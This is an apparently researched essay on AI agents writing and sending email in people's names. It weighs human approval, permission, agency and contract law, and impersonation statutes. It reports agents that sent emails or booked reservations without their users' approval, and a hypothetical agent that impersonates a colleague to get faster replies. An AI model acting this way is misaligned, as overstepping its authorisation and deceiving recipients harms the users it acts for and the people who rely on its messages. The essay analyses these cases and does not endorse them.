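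If the 91% figure applied to ordinary emails, an agent that sent twenty a day would send about two of them without asking. Anyone who thinks a person must send every message would find that unacceptable, and it is a good reason to have software block the agent from sending. But the figures are more than a year old and cover purchases and other actions as well as email. OpenAI's current page on permissions gives no newer rate, and Anthropic does not say how often its Auto mode check misses something.

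ChatGPT agent had a second safeguard, called Watch Mode. When the agent used its browser in a sensitive place such as an email account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This kept someone present but didn't ensure that they read the message.

Software blocks can also fail. The OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026) describes a flaw that let ChatGPT send texts from a Mac without approval. The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not identify any message sent this way, so it is weak evidence that anyone was affected.

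### Approving without reading

Critics of this view say people will stop reading the drafts. Maria checks the first few messages her agent shows her. By the hundredth, when nearly all of them have been fine, she clicks "Allow" as she would on a cookie notice. She is then formally responsible for messages she has never read, and Tom is no better protected than if the agent had sent them on its own. He may even be worse off, because Maria will believe she checked them.

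It is plausible that people who approve many requests stop reading them, but there is little direct evidence. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user who manages projects in the app Notion complains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time it updates a page. The user approves these requests "every time" and wants ChatGPT to ask only about riskier changes. This is one person's experience, and it concerns database entries, which are easier to correct than emails. It also doesn't show that the user had stopped reading, because somebody who checks every request and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as somebody who checks none. To tell them apart, a researcher could put deliberate errors into some drafts and count how many people approve them.

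The other half of the objection is that waiting for approval takes time. Maria got an agent so that she would not have to deal with every email about Thursday's meeting. If Tom replies at nine in the evening and the agent needs her approval to answer, either he waits or she picks up her phone. Having the agent start a task when an email arrives is much less useful if the task then has to wait for her.

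Defenders can reasonably answer that reading is quicker than writing. If Maria's agent drafts twenty emails a day and she spends thirty seconds reviewing each, she finishes in ten minutes. That saves time on letters that would have taken her an hour or two to compose, but not on "Monday at ten is fine", which she could have typed in the time it took to review it. People weigh this differently. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that Google Workspace users were divided when Claude gained the ability to send from Gmail.

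### Approval according to risk

A common compromise is to ask the person for approval only when a mistake would matter. People should pay more attention to each request if there are fewer of them, and routine messages would no longer have to wait.

Deciding which emails are routine is difficult. OpenAI says that an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo, and it gives sending an email as an example. Almost any message to Tom could meet those criteria, since it can't be taken back once he has read it. A useful scheme would have to distinguish between emails. It might let the agent confirm a time with someone Maria already writes to, but make it ask before it contacts a stranger, adds a recipient, discusses money, or says anything about her that she did not supply. Software can easily check whether an address is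 new, but recognising that "we look forward to continuing at the usual volume" might commit the company to an order takes judgement, and the agent that missed the problem when it wrote the sentence may miss it again.

Instinct is an awkward case for this compromise. Stanton objected to the lack of permission. She called the email innocuous, so a system that asked only about risky messages might well have sent it, and she would have been just as annoyed. A risk-based scheme meets her objection only if she has agreed beforehand to let the agent send that kind of message, and anyone who agrees to that has given up the rule that a person must send. That may be the right choice for meeting times, but calling it "human approval" is misleading, because no human approved the message.

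### What a real review would include

The view works as its defenders intend only if Maria has seen what Tom will see when she presses "Allow". At a minimum, the approval screen should open with the full text, the attachments and every recipient, including anyone copied in, and show whether the message joins an existing thread. If the agent is answering Tom, the screen should also show his last email, because Maria can't check a reply like "Yes, that's fine" without seeing the question.

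She also needs to know where the claims in the draft came from. If she asked the agent to move the meeting and it mentioned an illness, the screen could highlight that sentence as something she never told it. This would probably help more than another general warning, because it points her to the part she can best judge. She should be able to edit the text as easily as approve it. If the agent changes a word or an address after she approves the message, the approval should lapse. The system should keep a copy of exactly what she approved, in case she and Tom later disagree about the price.

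None of this would guarantee that she reads it. An employer could require a second person to look at contracts or large orders, and could test reviewers with planted errors, but nobody will do either for an email about Monday.

Even a careful reviewer may be the wrong person to send the message. Suppose the agent drafts an email signed "David", and Maria reads every word, corrects the date and sends it. This satisfies the rule that a person must send the message, yet David may know nothing about it. The rule therefore has to require that the sender be the named person or someone he has allowed to send for him. But if David's permission makes it acceptable for Maria to send the email, it is no longer obvious why the agent could not send it with his permission too.

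## The view that the named person's permission is enough

On the third view, a message is acceptable if the person whose name is on it agreed to it. Maria's agent may write and send emails as Maria, without labeling them or showing her each one, as long as they fall within what she has allowed. It may also write as David if David has agreed. His agreement would not be enough for the agent to forge his address, because the company owns the domain, but if the agent did so with his agreement, the complaint would be the company's rather than David's.

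### Why permission might be enough

Readers usually take the name on a letter to identify the person who will answer for it, not the person who typed it. A member of parliament signs replies that her staff wrote, and a constituent who receives one wants to know whether she will vote for the bill. She answers for the reply, as Maria does for a draft she reads and sends.

American commercial law works in much the same way. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for the states to adopt. Its official comments describe three emailed purchase orders. A person types her own name on the first, her employee types it on the second with her authority, and her computer adds it to the third automatically when stock runs low. The commissioners attribute all three orders to her, as the law already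 would if the orders were on paper.

Some people need this kind of help. A woman who can no longer use her hands may dictate to a carer, and a man who has lost words after a stroke may tell his daughter roughly what he means and let her write the sentences. Nobody calls these messages forgeries. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, writes that an AI assistant's help can be "transformative" for people stretched by demanding jobs, caregiving or a disability, although she wants much tighter permission rules. The two stricter views would burden such people more than they would burden Maria. A label would set their emails apart from everyone else's, and reading and approving every message may be the task they need help with.

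### How one person can bind another

The law of agency covers cases in which the law treats one person's actions as though someone else had done them (Open Casebook, *Agency Law*, 2025). The person represented is the principal, and the representative is the agent. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, so it helps to start with a human one.

Suppose Maria tells her assistant, Lena, to pay Tom no more than $10 a part, and Lena accepts his offer of 5,000 parts at $12. (Legally, Maria is buying as her employer's agent, but for simplicity this example treats the purchase as hers.) Whether Maria owes Tom $60,000 depends on what she told Lena, what Tom could reasonably believe about Lena's authority, and what Maria does when she finds out.

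Lena has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what Maria has communicated to her, that Maria wants her to do this. With a clear limit of $10, she doesn't have it. If Maria had said only "get them by Friday, whatever it takes", she might. A good price would not make up for missing authority. *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a textbook chapter, describes a seller who asks a broker to find a buyer for his land at $150,000 or more. She finds one at $160,000 and signs the contract for him, but her signature does not bind him because he had asked her only to find a buyer.

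Even without actual authority, Lena has apparent authority if Tom reasonably believes that she can act for Maria and his belief can be traced to something Maria did. Lena's own assurances are not enough. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates the rule with two cases that bear on email.

In the first, a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express bought scrap railway cars and paid $115,757.36 with a cheque that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address but did not employ him. The court held in 2006 that the address alone did not make it reasonable to believe he could buy railway cars for the company. It pointed out that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president.

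In the other case, the principal lost. Thomas Edison's company hired an agent to book singers for recitals that promoted its records, and told him to offer pay that depended on each recital's revenue. He promised them unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business. The singers didn't know about the restriction and had no reason to suspect it, so the company had to pay.

If Lena has settled prices with Tom for a year and $12 is an ordinary price, she is like Edison's agent, and Maria probably has to pay. If Lena has only ever arranged meetings, Tom is closer to the man who sold the railway cars.

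Maria can also ratify the purchase, which means approving it afterwards so that the law treats it as authorised from the start. She could ratify it by telling Tom that $12 is fine, or by using the parts once she knows the price. She has to accept the whole bargain, so she can't keep the delivery date and refuse the price. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices his AI software had quoted to customers. That resembles ratification, though he may only have wanted to keep the customers.

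If the contract binds Maria, Lena may owe her the extra $10,000 for ignoring the limit. If it doesn't bind her, Tom may be able to recover his losses from Lena, because a person who claims to act for someone else implicitly promises that she has the authority to do so.

### Why an AI system is not a legal agent

Agency is a relationship between two persons who agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. A company can be a legal person, but a computer program can't, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. DeMott, who was the lead drafter of the standard American restatement of agency law, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter or a fax machine, and in a 2026 article she applies the same analysis to current AI agents. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews that article approvingly and adds that software has no assets, which a legal agent needs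 because it can owe compensation to its principal or to third parties.

This takes away one of Maria's best defences. With Lena, she could argue that she had set a limit and that Tom had no good reason to think Lena could agree prices. If her AI agent uses her account to accept $12 a part, no other person has exceeded their authority. Under the general rule in UETA's comments, whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, and DeMott applies this even to malfunctions that the user did not foresee. Maria would therefore probably owe Tom $12 a part in some cases where a disobedient human assistant would not have bound her.

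UETA calls the tool an "electronic agent", meaning a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing what it does. Such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about the terms, and the intention that contract law requires comes from how people programmed and used the machine. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted UETA. It applies to business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and a court could infer that agreement from Maria and Tom's past emails.

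The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code) has a similar rule with an explicit condition. A contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person it would bind. This condition is easy to meet if Maria set up the agent to negotiate with suppliers, but harder if a stranger's email tricked the agent into accepting. UETA lets people use evidence of forgery or fraud to dispute that a message was theirs, but its drafters were thinking of hackers who break in, and Maria gave the agent her login.

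Neither law settles which price applies. UETA leaves mistakes largely to ordinary contract law but has a special rule for individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If Tom typed $1.20 instead of $12 and Maria's agent gave him no chance to correct it, he might be able to withdraw, provided he told her promptly and had not already benefited. Maria can't use this rule, because the error came from her own software. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which would help her most if Tom had reason to know that something was wrong, as he should if he saw an acceptance at $120 rather than $12.

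### What courts have decided so far

The best-known decision on an automated system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a customer he could get a price that the airline did not want to give. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible and, as Mik notes, treated the chatbot as part of the website, not as a separate entity. The decision only indirectly supports treating Maria's agent as her tool, because the tribunal compensated the customer for misleading information and did not enforce a contract that software had negotiated.

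An American court took a similar approach in August 2026, after Amazon sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws over its AI agent, which shopped on Amazon for users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's view that "the user", not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the judges did not consider the agent a person under the statute and found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents. The judges were deciding who had accessed a computer, at a preliminary stage of the case, so their ruling doesn't settle whether Maria must pay Tom.

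Some people would prefer to give programs the status of legal agents. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that this would protect both their users and the people who deal with them. It might well help Maria, who could then say that her agent had exceeded its authority. But the rest of agency law would also apply to her, including the rule that a principal is presumed to know what her agent knows. If the agent had read an old email in which Tom warned of a defect, a court might treat Maria as having read it too.

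DeMott suggests borrowing only the rules on apparent authority from agency law, which would make people responsible for an AI tool's actions if they present it to others as able to act for them. Mik doubts that this would often work, because those rules assume that the third party sees both a principal and an agent. When software writes from Maria's account, Tom sees only Maria. Mik also thinks the rules may be unnecessary here, since the user of a tool is liable anyway.

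Desai and Riedl take a more practical approach and treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent. Maria's purchasing system could reject any order above $10, whatever the agent had written. That seems more useful to her than a better legal argument afterwards, but it works only if the purchase has to go through the system. If the agent emails "we accept", that email may bind her before any order exists.

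### What valid permission would include

Maria may have to honour the $12 price even though she never agreed to it. The law does this to protect Tom, who could not see her instructions. A message can therefore bind the named person without their permission, so someone who holds the third view should care about what Maria actually allowed.

Software often does more than its user has allowed. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. She has approved the budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. Vogel says an investor asked Instinct, the assistant that had emailed without Stanton's approval, to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. The land broker also assumed she had more permission than she'd been given when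 she signed.

Permission that an agent could follow would have to be much more specific than "David says it's fine". If David were going on leave, he might agree to something like this:

| Term | What David agrees to |
|---|---|
| Who may write | Maria, using the company's email agent |
| Topics | Meetings and delivery dates, but no prices or personal matters |
| Recipients | Tom and one named colleague at his firm |
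| Actions | Propose and confirm times; ask David about anything else |
| Duration | Until he returns on 14 June |
| Withdrawal | At any time, by telling Maria or switching it off himself |

The first line is easy to overlook. If David once told Maria to "answer Tom for me", he was trusting her judgement, and he may not have expected software to read his correspondence and imitate him. The list of recipients matters because David might be happy for the agent to write to Tom but appalled if it wrote to his manager.

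Withdrawing permission has to stop messages already waiting to go out and take effect in every system that holds a copy of the permission. Vogel mentions an Instinct tester who received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account. David should also tell Tom that he has withdrawn permission. Under agency law, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, so Tom may go on relying on messages in David's name until he has reason to know that the arrangement is over.

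At common law, a person who lost mental capacity automatically lost the power to act through an agent, just when he was likely to need one most. DeMott notes that every US jurisdiction now lets people sign a document in advance that keeps an agent's authority in force after they lose capacity. An ordinary software setting is unlikely to qualify, and the document would still appoint a person, who might then use the software. Someone with early dementia could sign such a document to choose who will later supervise his email agent.

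Death ends the authority to act in a person's name, even if that authority was designed to survive incapacity, and an executor takes over the estate. If David died on leave, the agent would not detect his death and could go on confirming his meetings until somebody turned it off, so permission should lapse unless he renews it. A birthday letter he wrote for his daughter and scheduled before he died is different, because the words are his and she will know when he wrote them.

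Even if David gives complete permission, others don't have to deal with his software. In the Perplexity case, the trial court distinguished a user's consent from the platform's authorisation, as JOLT Digest explains, although the appeal court vacated its order on the question of access. Similarly, banks may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Tom can't see David's table of terms either. Whether the agent itself can tell that David agreed to them is a separate problem.

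### Conditions from the debate on digital duplicates

Philosophers have asked similar questions about digital duplicates, which are partial copies of real people that can act with some independence. An agent that learned Maria's style from her sent folder and answers as she would is close to being one, while an agent that only puts her name under "Monday at ten is fine" hardly counts. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, by Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, covers simulations of living, recently deceased and historical people.

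The most relevant proposal comes from John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, whose 2024 principle Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* seeks to combine with enforceable legal rights. They hold that it is permissible to create and use a duplicate when five conditions are met:

1. The person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It does at least some good.
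3. The people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Somebody has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

Their idea of consent requires that the person know who is making the copy and why, be able to try it before others do, be asked again if the use changes, and be free to withdraw at any time. For most email agents, that would mean showing Maria sample replies to people she knows before the agent sends any.

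The third condition appears to rule out the permission view, since Tom would have to know that he was not hearing from Maria. But Danaher and Nyholm present the five conditions as sufficient and leave open whether a duplicate could be acceptable without one of them, so their principle doesn't show that an unlabelled email is wrong when Maria has consented. It does show that, although they defend duplicates carefully, they did not think consent was enough to establish that a duplicate is permissible. Their principle doesn't fully answer whether Tom has a complaint of his own when Maria has consented.

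### What Maria can't delegate

Permission works well for commitments. If Maria authorises the sentence "we will pay $10 a part", the company will pay $10 a part, no matter who wrote it. But her permission can't make a statement true if it is about what she has personally done, thought or felt. If her employer asks staff to confirm that they have read the new safety instructions, she can let her agent send "I have read them", but the sentence is false until she reads them.

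Sworn statements are the clearest legal example. UETA lets people sign and notarise documents electronically, but according to its comments, this removes only the need for paper and a stamp. In the comments' example, a buyer swears to defects in some goods, and a court clerk in the room administers the oath and watches her sign electronically. Many states now allow a notary to do this by video, but the person who knows the facts still has to swear to them. Maria's agent could draft her statement about a faulty delivery, but it could not take the oath for her, however broad her permission, because the oath is meant to make her answerable for whether she believes what she signs.

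Apologies are similar, though less formal. If Maria insulted Tom in a meeting, "I'm sorry" tells him that she has recognised what she did. She may need help with the wording, and an apology that she reads, means and sends is still hers. But if she has told her agent to smooth over any disagreement with suppliers, it may apologise before she has noticed that Tom was offended. Danaher and Nyholm describe a busy man who sends a duplicate to chat with his spouse each evening, so the spouse gets conversation but not his attention. They also accept that customs differ, and that paying professional mourners shows respect in some cultures but would seem cold in others.

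Condolences are the hardest case for the view, because the message asks nothing of Tom and commits Maria to nothing. Suppose the agent reads that Tom's mother has died and, under a standing permission to keep in touch with suppliers, sends him three kind sentences signed "Maria". When he thanks her on Monday, she doesn't know what for. Tom would have had no complaint about a printed card with somebody else's verse in it if Maria had signed it, because she would have heard the news and decided to write. A defender of the permission view could require Maria to approve each condolence after learning of the death. But if she sees the note in her sent folder before they meet, and Tom is comforted by it and never finds out that the agent sent it, it is hard to say who has been hurt.

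## The view that only harmful deception should be forbidden

The fourth view forbids a message only if it deceives someone to their harm. Who wrote the message, who sent it and whether the named person agreed don't matter in themselves. The condolence note that comforts Tom and hurts nobody is therefore acceptable. Maria's agent could even write as David without asking him, as long as nobody, including David and Tom, would be harmed.

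### Parody, fiction, history and phishing drills

People often attribute invented words to real people without wronging anyone. A novelist invents letters from Napoleon to his brother, and a history teacher has pupils question an AI system that answers as Abraham Lincoln. In 1983 Hustler magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity in an outhouse. Falwell sued. The jury found that nobody could reasonably take the text as fact, and in 1988 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him.

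None of these writers had permission. Napoleon and Lincoln could not give it, and Falwell would have refused. A permission rule without exceptions would forbid a good deal of satire. Supporters of the harm view say it is the only one of the four views that needs no exception for satire, because it is based on what makes impersonation wrong.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Readers of a novel know that Napoleon didn't write it, so any of the four views could allow fiction. Phishing drills are a proper test because they work only if the reader believes the message at first. In a drill, a company sends its staff a fake email, often in a manager's name, and those who click the link learn that it was a test.

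Drills can go wrong even when the company has authorised them. In a 2021 drill, the British operator West Midlands Trains emailed staff that its managing director, Julian Edwards, wanted to thank them with a one-off payment for their work during the pandemic. Staff who clicked learned there was no payment. Nobody lost money, but the rail union TSSA condemned the exercise, and its complaint would have been the same whether or not Edwards had approved the use of his name. Someone who holds the harm view has to decide whether the staff's disappointment counts as harm.

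A surprise party is a clearer case of harmless deception. Tom is about to retire, and Maria's agent writes to him as David, inviting him to a meeting about invoices. When Tom arrives, his friends are waiting for him. The message deceived Tom, and David never agreed to the use of his name, but everybody is pleased.

### California's online impersonation law

California Penal Code section 528.5 comes close to putting this view into law. California Legislature's *SB 1411* (2010), which created the offence, requires all of the following:

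1. The person acts knowingly.
2. There is no consent.
3. The impersonation is credible, meaning that someone else did believe it, or would, and reasonably.
4. The victim of the impersonation is an actual person. An invented name like "Isabella Cognita" does not count.
5. It happens on a website or by other electronic means, which include opening an email account in the other person's name.
6. The purpose is to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud another person.

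The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine and a year in a county jail. Anyone who suffers a loss can also sue for compensation.

The last element excludes most of what Maria's agent might do as David.

| Message in David's name | Does section 528.5 apply? |
|---|---|
| David agreed, and the message moves a meeting | No, because he consented |
| Maria wrongly believes David agreed | Probably not, and certainly not without a harmful purpose |
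| Maria knows he didn't agree, but moves a meeting he had forgotten | No, because she means well |
| The same message makes Tom waste a train fare | No, because the loss was not her purpose |
| "David" insults Tom so that David will lose the account | Yes, because she means to harm David |
| "David" asks Tom to pay a bank account that Maria controls | Yes, because she means to defraud Tom |
| "David" announces that he has been elected Pope | No, because nobody would believe it |

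Forging David's address makes the message more credible but adds nothing to the offence. A technical standard like DMARC treats a forged address very differently from a false display name, but whether either is a crime under section 528.5 depends on whether the sender meant harm.

The statute differs from the view in the case of the wasted train fare, because the offence depends on purpose rather than harm. An agent can cause real trouble in Tom's life without anyone having broken this law. The California Legislature also left "harming" undefined. Losing an account is surely harm, but it is less clear that an afternoon's embarrassment is.

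The wording also leaves unclear whether Maria has to know that David hasn't consented. If she honestly misremembered a conversation with him, California's general mistake-of-fact defence would probably protect her.

### An older offence and the bot law

An older California offence does not depend on harm in the same way. Penal Code section 529 makes it a crime to impersonate someone and, while doing so, commit one of several further acts. These include signing or publishing a document in the other person's name, intending people to rely on it as true, and doing anything that might make that person liable to a lawsuit or a payment, or that might benefit the impersonator or anyone else.

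In *People v. Rathert* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that section 529's provision on acts that might create a liability or a benefit doesn't require an intention to bring about either. The impersonator only has to intend to impersonate someone and to do the act. Suppose Maria has her agent accept Tom's price in David's name, knowing that David hasn't agreed but sure that he would want the deal. She means no harm, so section 528.5 doesn't apply, but the email might make David liable to pay, and it benefits Tom. A prosecutor could plausibly charge her under section 529, which carries a fine of up to $10,000 and can be a felony. Moving a meeting in David's name is much less likely to qualify, though "benefit" can be read broadly.

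Someone who holds the harm view would consider section 529 either too broad or a sensible precaution. Unlike the surprise party, committing David to a payment exposes him to a risk even if it turns out well, and a person can reasonably call that risk a harm.

As passed in 2018, California's bot law, section 17941 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also intends to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Users are not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot.

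Under the law, it doesn't matter whose name the bot uses. If "David" urges Tom to buy surplus parts and lies about their condition, the law might apply whether David is invented or real, and even if he agreed to the message. It doesn't apply if "David" only moves a meeting. The law may not cover email at all. It defines "online" by reference to public-facing websites and applications, and a bot as an account whose activity is substantially all automated, whereas Maria still writes many of her own emails. The EU's Article 50 requires disclosure whatever the sender's motive, so it covers far more of what an email agent does.

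### Canada and France

Section 403 of Canada's Criminal Code applies to anyone who "fraudulently personates another person, living or dead" with one of several intentions, including gaining an advantage for oneself or someone else, obtaining property, and disadvantaging the person impersonated or anyone else. The maximum sentence is ten years.

"Advantage" covers more than California's list of harmful purposes. If Maria writes as David because Tom gives David better prices, she is seeking an advantage, even if she means no harm. The word "fraudulently" should still exclude the surprise party message.

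French law gives more weight to the person whose name is used. Article 226-4-1 of the Penal Code punishes taking another person's identity, or using data that identifies them, in order to disturb their peace or someone else's, or to damage their honour or reputation. The basic penalty is up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. Silly emails in David's name, meant only to annoy him, could be a crime in France even if nobody lost money. But French law also requires a bad purpose, so a kind message in David's name would be as lawful there as in California.

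### The FTC's impersonation rule

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has an impersonation rule that does not depend on motive. Since April 2024, the rule has prohibited anyone from "materially and falsely" posing, in or affecting commerce, as a government body, a business or an officer of either. It also prohibits false claims of affiliation with them. "Materially" means the pretence is likely to affect what someone does about goods or services.

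The rule defines officers to include employees, so it may already protect David at work. If a stranger's agent emails Tom as "David from purchasing" and places an order, the stranger is posing as an employee of a business to order goods. If the agent instead writes to David's sister as David and asks her for money, the rule doesn't apply, because the agent is impersonating him only as a private person.

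In 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover individuals, "whether real or fictitious". Its examples of prohibited conduct included messaging someone while posing as an individual and spoofing an email address with an individual's name. The agency was mostly concerned with fraud. From 2019 to 2023, consumers reported 152,696 cases in which someone had impersonated a relative or friend, with losses of about $339 million. Reported losses to romance scams over the same period were nearly $5 billion.

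Deceptive impersonation of individuals already violates section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on deceptive practices, so the proposal would have changed the remedies without making anything newly illegal. In 2021 the Supreme Court made it much harder for the FTC to recover money for victims. With a specific rule, the agency can go straight to federal court for refunds and seek civil penalties for a first offence.

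The proposal also dealt with suppliers. An earlier draft had covered anyone who provided the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. Telecoms and technology groups objected that this could make a company liable for frauds it knew nothing about, so the FTC limited the 2024 version to suppliers who know, or have reason to know, that others will use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. In announcing it, the FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Supports FTC Extension of Impersonation Rule* welcomed the protection of individuals and asked the agency to cover AI developers and deployers too.

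In a December 2024 notice in the Federal Register (2024), the FTC announced that it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". Industry commenters had objected mostly to this provision, disputing whether companies would have to police misuse of their products, what that would cost and whether it would discourage useful tools. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the supplier provision but supported protecting individuals.

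The FTC held a hearing on the remaining proposal on 17 January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, which spoke at the hearing. The administration changed three days later. Crowell & Moring's *How FTC Consumer Protection May Fare Under Reg Freeze* found it hard to predict what the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would do with the rules he inherited.

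By late 2026 the FTC had apparently not adopted the ban on impersonating individuals. The proposal would have added "Individuals" to the rule's title, but when the FTC (2026) asked on 24 September for comments on a possible update, its name for the rule still mentioned only government and businesses. For this update, the agency is instead considering how online platforms may promote scams by optimising advertisements, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) identifies the request for comments as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step.

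It is unclear whether the FTC has formally dropped the 2024 proposal. Its *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the impersonation rule among current rulemakings without specifying which change is under consideration. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) puts enforcing existing law ahead of writing new rules and does not mention individuals. The agency does use its existing impersonation rule, and in October it reported winning more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect, according to Newsroom America.

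### When the agent chose to impersonate

So far Maria has known what her agent was doing. Suppose instead that she tells it only to get Tom to agree to Monday as quickly as possible. The agent finds that Tom answers David within minutes but takes days to answer Maria, so it writes to Tom as David.

Section 528.5 applies to a "person" who acts "knowingly". The agent is not a legal person, and Maria neither requested the impersonation nor knew about it. If she had requested it, using an agent would not have protected her, because criminal law has long treated someone who acts through an unwitting helper as having committed the crime personally. The company that developed the agent was even less directly involved. It may know that its agents sometimes impersonate people, but not that this one would do it to Tom. Nobody is therefore criminally responsible for the impersonation, even if the message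 harmed someone.

If Maria finds the email in her sent folder and lets the agent continue the conversation as David, she is knowingly impersonating him from then on. Finding the email is not itself a crime, and a prosecutor would still have to prove a harmful purpose. If the agent has done this three times before and she has avoided checking on purpose, a court might treat her deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

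The agent's logs might contain a sentence like "Tom replies faster to David". That would help an engineer work out why the agent did it, but it wouldn't be evidence of what Maria intended.

Civil law leaves less of a gap. A contract made by software can bind Maria even if she did not foresee what the software would do, as with the $12 parts. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Tom would still have to establish a claim, for example by showing that Maria was negligent in giving the agent so much freedom, or that its developer was negligent in releasing it.

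Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to deceive, although civil penalties for breaking a rule do require some form of knowledge. The abandoned supplier provision might have applied more broadly. A developer whose tests showed its agent writing in colleagues' names would have had trouble denying that it had "reason to know". Lawyers would have argued over whether the provision covered an agent acting on its own, since the FTC had suppliers to human fraudsters in mind.

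The gap also matters to developers who want to build the harm view into an agent. Lawmakers can define an offence by a person's purpose, but a developer has to give the agent a rule it can apply before it sends the message, such as "do not write as someone else if this could foreseeably hurt anybody". To follow that rule, the agent has to predict the message's effects, which it would not need to do if it always wrote as itself. Moving a meeting in David's name might look harmless to an agent that doesn't know he has booked Monday off for an operation. Even the surprise party could do harm if Tom cancelled a hospital appointment because he thought he was needed to discuss invoices. An agent trained to finish tasks may also be too ready to judge a useful deception harmless.

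### Free speech and broader laws

A legislature could avoid the need for these predictions by banning all impersonation without consent. In the United States, such a law would face objections under the First Amendment, which protects much false speech.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Xavier Alvarez had told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and the law did not require the government to prove that anyone had lost anything by believing him. Six justices voted against the law but disagreed on the reasoning. Justice Breyer, who wrote for two of them, distinguished laws against impersonating officials, partly because such laws may require proof that the deceit led somebody to act differently. After *Alvarez*, statutes that require a harmful purpose are safer from constitutional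 challenge, and section 528.5 already required one.

In 2014 New York's highest court ruled that a trivial injury or benefit is not enough to make impersonation a crime. The case concerned Raphael Golb, a lawyer who opened email accounts in the names of scholars who disagreed with his father about the Dead Sea Scrolls. In some of the messages, a professor at New York University appeared to admit plagiarism. Golb said he was writing satire, but the court upheld several of his convictions for criminal impersonation because he had meant readers to believe the messages and think less of the professor. It also struck down a separate harassment law under which he had been convicted.

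A workable test for satire, suggested by *Golb*, is whether the writer wants readers to see the joke. The test is harder to apply to an agent, since a mock resignation letter from David that works as a joke in the office newsletter could do him serious harm if it landed in his manager's inbox.

Requiring a label does not necessarily solve the constitutional problem. In 2024 California restricted deceptive AI-made content about elections and required satirists to label theirs. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. That October a federal judge blocked most of it because it restricted political speech too broadly.

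An email to Tom about invoices is very different from a campaign video. Misleading commercial speech gets little constitutional protection, so a narrow law against business emails in other people's names might well survive a constitutional challenge. A state would find it much harder to defend a law that punished the surprise party deception.

### David's claim to his own name

The main objection to the harm view is that it leaves out the person whose name is used. Suppose an agent writes to Tom as David, without David's knowledge, to thank Tom for ten years of good work. Tom is delighted. David learns of the message when Tom telephones, close to tears, to thank him. David has lost no money and his reputation has improved, but somebody else decided what he would say to an old colleague. He now has to pretend he wrote the message or humiliate them both by admitting he didn't.

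American law gives him little protection. According to *Is This Real?* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley, the right of publicity protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice, and states are adding laws against AI-generated replicas of real people. A thank-you email isn't a commercial use, and it doesn't imitate his face or voice. French law might treat the email as a disturbance of his peace, but only if someone had sent it for that purpose.

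A defender of the harm view can answer that losing control of one's name is itself a harm. That is plausible, but it turns the harm view into the permission view with an exception for parody and fiction, because if every unauthorised use of David's name harms him, the agent needs his permission each time. The defender could instead count unauthorised use as a harm only when David would have minded, but then the agent has to guess what he would mind when it could ask him.

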